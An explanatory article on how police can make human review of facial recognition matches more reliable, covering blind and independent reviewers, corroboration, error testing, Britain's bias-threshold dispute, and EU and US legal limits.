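Scores, rankings and facts about a case can sway a reviewer. A police force can hide them at first by showing only the probe and the candidates in random order. Once the reviewer has recorded an answer, the software reveals the scores. The reviewer may then change the answer, but both answers stay on file.

The evidence for shuffling candidates is stronger than the evidence for hiding their scores. Fingerprint examiners chose the print at the top of the list more often, whether or not it was correct, but people who knew the threshold made some sensible use of real scores. Showing the scores late keeps that benefit. Shuffling slows the work because the reviewer can no longer start with the candidate most likely to be the true match.

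High similarity scores can mislead reviewers. A former guard at a Reno casino said in a sworn declaration that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The casino's security director said about 10% of alerts were false, while the guard said it was closer to 50%. Either way, a guard who took "100%" literally would see no reason to compare the faces.

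Detectives should keep case facts from the person comparing images. Under the Vigilant guide, analysts should check a promising candidate's criminal record, home address and past methods, then ask up to five colleagues for a peer review. If those colleagues hear about the criminal record, they may accept a weaker resemblance. Putting the peer review before the background check would avoid this at no extra cost, although in a small force everyone available may already know the case.

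"None of these" should also be a routine answer, since it is correct whenever the database has no image of the person being searched for. The reviewer's form can list it beside "possible match" and "cannot tell", and managers can count all three as completed work. A force that rewards staff for the number of leads they produce will discourage them from answering "none of these" when it is correct. Making rejection easier will cause reviewers to miss more true matches, so the force should measure both missed matches and false ones.

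### Adding another reviewer

A second review is most useful when the second reviewer does not know the first one's choice. Suppose two reviewers each accept a particular kind of lookalike 30% of the time. If they judge independently, both accept it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer sees the first one's choice and endorses 80% of the lookalikes the first accepted, both accept it 24% of the time (0.3 × 0.8).

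The table also assumes that each reviewer working alone accepts 80% of true mates and that a reviewer who sees a colleague's correct choice endorses it 95% of the time. The last column assumes the candidate had a 10% chance of being the right person before the review.

| Procedure | Lookalikes accepted | True mates accepted | Chance that an accepted candidate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 80% | 23% |
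| Two, the second sees the first's choice | 24% | 76% | 26% |
| Two, working independently | 9% | 64% | 44% |

Review by someone who knows the earlier answer adds little. Independent review adds much more, but it loses a fifth of the true matches that one reviewer would have accepted, and an accepted candidate is still more likely to be wrong than right. Accepting the majority decision of three independent reviewers would keep 90% of true matches but let through 22% of lookalikes.

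Keeping reviewers apart doesn't make their errors fully independent, because some lookalikes fool nearly everyone. If half of the lookalikes fool 50% of reviewers and the other half fool 10%, each reviewer accepts 30% on average, but two reviewers both accept 13%, rather than the 9% expected if their errors were independent.

The second reviewer should receive the whole candidate list, unmarked, because a single photograph would reveal that a colleague had chosen it. The force should also send some lists on which the first reviewer found nobody, so that the second reviewer cannot infer from receiving a list that the first reviewer found a match.

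British police have two people review a facial match, but the reviews are not independent. The Home Office says a trained operator assesses the results from the Police National Database and passes any confirmed match to the investigating officer, who reviews it again. The officer therefore knows both the operator's answer and the facts of the case. This is a reasonable way to decide what to do with a lead, but the second review adds little independent evidence that the faces match.

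### Evidence from outside the match

Even two careful reviewers can judge only resemblance. Corroboration should come from facts that would probably differ between the offender and an innocent lookalike, such as where the candidate was at the time of the crime. Work records, travel records and fingerprints can provide such facts. A photo lineup built around the match mostly tests resemblance again.

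In Gatlin's case, the lineup was weak even as a test of resemblance. The victim had a brain injury and repeatedly said he could not remember his attackers. He leaned towards another man in the lineup, then wavered until an officer encouraged him to consider complexion and clothing. A judge later excluded the identification.

Many officers do not know that they need to corroborate a face match. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents to a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The survey covered 779 users of the Police National Database, 13% of those eligible, so the share among all users could be quite different. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* adds that some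 less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to make further enquiries.

An officer also has to take contrary evidence seriously. When police in Reno arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's face match linked him to a suspect, he was carrying a photo driving licence in a different name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected a conspiracy involving the licensing agency. His sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so they could check his fingerprints. The officer later testified that the match had required corroboration and had none.

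Corroboration takes time and can intrude on an innocent person's life, especially when police seek bank or phone records. An interview or a call to an employer may be enough to rule someone out.

### Getting the decision to the people who act

At Kenwood High School, reviewers cancelled a false gun alert, but armed police still came because the principal reportedly missed the cancellation. A safer system would send officers only after a reviewer confirmed the alert, so a missed message would not result in an armed response. This would delay the response to a real gun, so the school would need reviewers who could answer within seconds.

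In a criminal investigation, the judge who considers a warrant also needs to know how police found the suspect. The application should include the probe image, the length of the candidate list, any reviewer's doubts and the evidence against the match. If police hide the face search, they can lose the case. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* describes a Cleveland murder investigation in which police left a face search out of a warrant application. They found what they said was the murder weapon, but the trial judge excluded it, and prosecutors appealed.

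### Test searches and records

Reviewers rarely learn whether they were right, so an agency has to create test cases with known answers. It can mix these into ordinary work, using both searches where the person is in the database (mate-present) and searches where the person is not (mate-absent). This lets the agency measure each reviewer's errors and makes reviewers more familiar with whichever answer is rarer. Test cases need realistic images, and the software must keep candidates from these cases out of real investigations.

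The main drawback is the number of tests required. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a candidate in ten of 100 mate-absent tests, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 18%. A force with 20 reviewers would need 2,000 such tests to estimate each reviewer's error rate even this roughly, but far fewer to estimate the whole team's rate. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) also calls for routine tests for bias from the software, its training data or the choice of people on a watchlist.

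As well as running tests, the force should record what happens in real cases. For each search, it can store the software version, the threshold, the full list of candidates, each reviewer's answer and the action that followed. It can later add whether the match proved right, wrong or impossible to settle.

Few forces seem able to do this now. Computer Weekly reports that a 2025 review found Police Scotland had no information on how many face identifications led to arrests or resolved cases, or on the rate of false positives. In England and Wales, forces must audit 1% of their searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more, while 22 sent incomplete figures or none.

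Total identifications can mislead when used to compare people with software. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 suspects from 17,760 images in a year, and that software accounted for 2,126 of them. Mike Neville, a former detective who founded the force's super-recogniser unit, argues that the money should go to staff instead of software. But the figures don't show which identifications were correct, or whether people and software worked on equally difficult images.

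Staff must also be free to record mistakes. According to court records, a detective in Reno concluded that Killinger's arrest was wrongful and was ordered not to write a report about it.

### When a machine should pass a case to a person

Reviewing every case is impractical for a border gate or a shop camera that makes thousands of comparisons a day. In principle, the system should send a case to a person when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of review:

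(1 − *p*) × *C* > *r*

Here *p* is the probability that the machine's answer is right, *C* is the cost of a wrong answer, and *r* is the cost of a review. If an error costs $10,000 and a review costs $20, the system should send every case with *p* below 99.8% to human review.

This rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer's answer replaces the machine's and is right with probability *q*, review is worthwhile only when:

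(*q* − *p*) × *C* > *r*

With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the cut-off for *p* falls to 94.8%. When *p* is 97%, review would raise the expected cost from $300 to $520. A reviewer could still be worth the money if they contribute outside evidence or if the system combines their judgment with its own output.

A machine can also learn when to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add a "defer" output to a classifier's usual list of classes. They train it on examples that come with both the correct answer and a person's answer. In its basic form, the training penalty for each example is:

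penalty = −log(share for the correct class) − *h* × log(share for "defer")

*h* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not, so training raises the "defer" output on the kinds of example that people handle well. Training can then fit the classifier mainly to the rest. The researchers proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this penalty gives the best division of work between person and classifier.

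Verma and Nalisnick (2022) showed that the method's estimates of how often the person is right can be badly calibrated, and proposed a version with better estimates. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) showed that earlier methods can miss a good division of work between person and machine even when a simple one exists.

All these methods can fail when the machine is confidently wrong. Suppose a classifier assigns a *p* of 99.9% to a group of fox photos it has labelled "dog". The expected cost appears to be $10 per photo, so none goes to a person. But every label is wrong, so the real cost is $10,000 per photo. A learned "defer" output has the same problem if the training examples contained no foxes, because its training didn't show that a person would do better on them.

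Random checks of confident answers find rare errors slowly, so for arrests it is simpler to review every match. If a wrongful arrest costs $1 million and a review costs $50, skipping the review saves money only when the machine's chance of error is below one in 20,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low would take about 60,000 similar decisions without an error.

### Britain's threshold dispute

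British police have already had to choose between fewer false candidates and more leads. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Police National Database and found that false positives were much more common for some groups. In *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister says that the Home Office received draft findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias in October.

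According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. After forces complained, the NPCC restored the old threshold. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the increase, but Biometric Update's account of the HMICFRS report says the NPCC told chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and reversed it later that month.

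The forces objected that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of limited benefit. Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access* reports that Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who speaks for the council on the issue, said the council had restored the threshold "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". A missed match can leave a dangerous offender free, and police regarded human review as the protection against false matches.

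Critics did not accept that the extra leads justified the bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. He added that false matches waste police time.

The fall from 56% to 14% combines correct and false leads, so it cannot settle the argument. British forces now make more than 300,000 searches a year, so the stricter setting would remove potential matches from about 126,000 of them. If the right person was among the candidates in one in ten of those 126,000 searches, the police would lose 12,600 good leads and avoid 113,400 useless sets of candidates. If it was half, they would lose 63,000 good leads and avoid 63,000 useless sets.

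The laboratory's results suggest most of the lost leads could have been false. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 cut the FPIR from 32.6% to 0.2% and lowered the TPIR by only 2.4 points. But those tests used mostly good photographs. With blurred camera images, more correct matches would fall below the stricter threshold. Police could estimate how many of the lost leads were false by following up a random sample of the searches that returned a candidate only at the lower threshold.

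Human review can reduce false leads without making them more equal between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory measured an FPIR of 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. If reviewers wrongly accepted a tenth of the false candidates in both groups, the rates would fall to about 1% and 0.04%. Black women would still face about 25 times as many false leads per mate-absent search.

Outdated software also made the trade-off harsher. The police database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec, the supplier, says its upgrades improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

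The public learned of the laboratory's results in December 2025 and of the reversal days later. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier. Elected police and crime commissioners were blunter, writing in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

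Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office does not set it. The department and the council had refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which setting was in use. After the HMICFRS report in November 2026, Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, said that police were still using "biased settings".

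HMICFRS could not determine for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. According to Council documents from November 2025, forces had reported none from searches of the national database, but this is weak reassurance because records are poor. New Statesman reports that Alvi Choudhury was arrested in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he says he has never visited.

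The government now plans to replace the algorithm with the Idemia software. Wilding and Boffey expected it to enter service in 2026, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that it is due to reach police in 2027. A planned law would require independent bias tests and create a regulator that could pause deployments. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, wants to know more about the regulator's powers and resources.

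Essex Police suspended live face recognition until it had reduced the risks of bias and inaccuracy, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. Police can suspend live recognition more easily than they can give up searches of recorded footage, because that footage may be the only lead in a case.

### What the law requires

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act bars organisations from acting on an identification from a remote biometric system until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. The rule covers searches that identify people at a distance, not one-to-one checks such as unlocking a phone.

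The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It requires the two people to check "separately", but does not expressly require that the second be unaware of the first one's answer. In the earlier example, that could be the difference between accepting 9% of lookalikes and accepting 24%. The Act's duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them until 2 December 2027.

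Article 26(10) separately forbids police from making a decision that has adverse legal effects based only on the result of a retrospective search. The ban still applies where a country has waived the two-person rule, though a decision based on both a match and a tainted lineup would not rest only on the match.

Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a face search, bars the city's police from arresting someone based only on a face match, or on a match plus a lineup that follows directly from it. Before holding a lineup, police need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The settlement also requires training and an audit of past cases. It applies only to Detroit, and the court can enforce it for four years.

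A federal ruling in Kentucky is based on the US Constitution rather than a settlement. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that police may not arrest people "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets Alain Vizcay Osorio continue his lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, over an arrest for cheque fraud.

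Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Kilmer signed a criminal complaint saying he had used investigative tools to find Osorio's mugshot, compared it with the video and concluded that the two men matched. The judge saw good reason to think a fuller account would not have produced a warrant. The police department's policy already treated face matches as leads that could not justify an arrest without further investigation.

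The ruling came before either side had presented its evidence, so the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge refused at this stage to grant qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal liability unless they violated clearly established rights. Other courts do not have to follow a trial court's decision, and this one does not settle how much corroboration is enough. A detective who follows a match with a lineup could argue that the lineup corroborates it.

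### Does review mainly shift blame?

Human review may protect organisations more than it protects suspects. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight they require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools.

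The Reno case fits this argument. The arresting officer, a rookie, took full responsibility in his testimony. But his sergeant had told him to make the arrest, the casino's software had reportedly rated the match 100% certain, and his department had no policy on face recognition. Suppliers can also point to their terms of use. Amazon, whose software Gatlin blames in a lawsuit, says it forbids police from using the product's face comparison in criminal investigations.

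Removing the reviewer would be worse, however. Kenwood's reviewers recognised the false gun alert, and none of the wrong live alerts in Western Australia led to an arrest. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts in London in 2024–25 were correct. Someone still needed to notice that the other ten were wrong. A reviewer can also ask for an alibi, which a similarity score does not take into account.

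Human review is therefore worth keeping where tests show that it catches errors, but agencies should not count untested reviewers as a safeguard. Green similarly proposes that governments show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The people who choose the software, threshold and training should also be responsible for errors. Killinger's lawyers are asking a federal court to hold the city of Reno liable for failing to train its officers.
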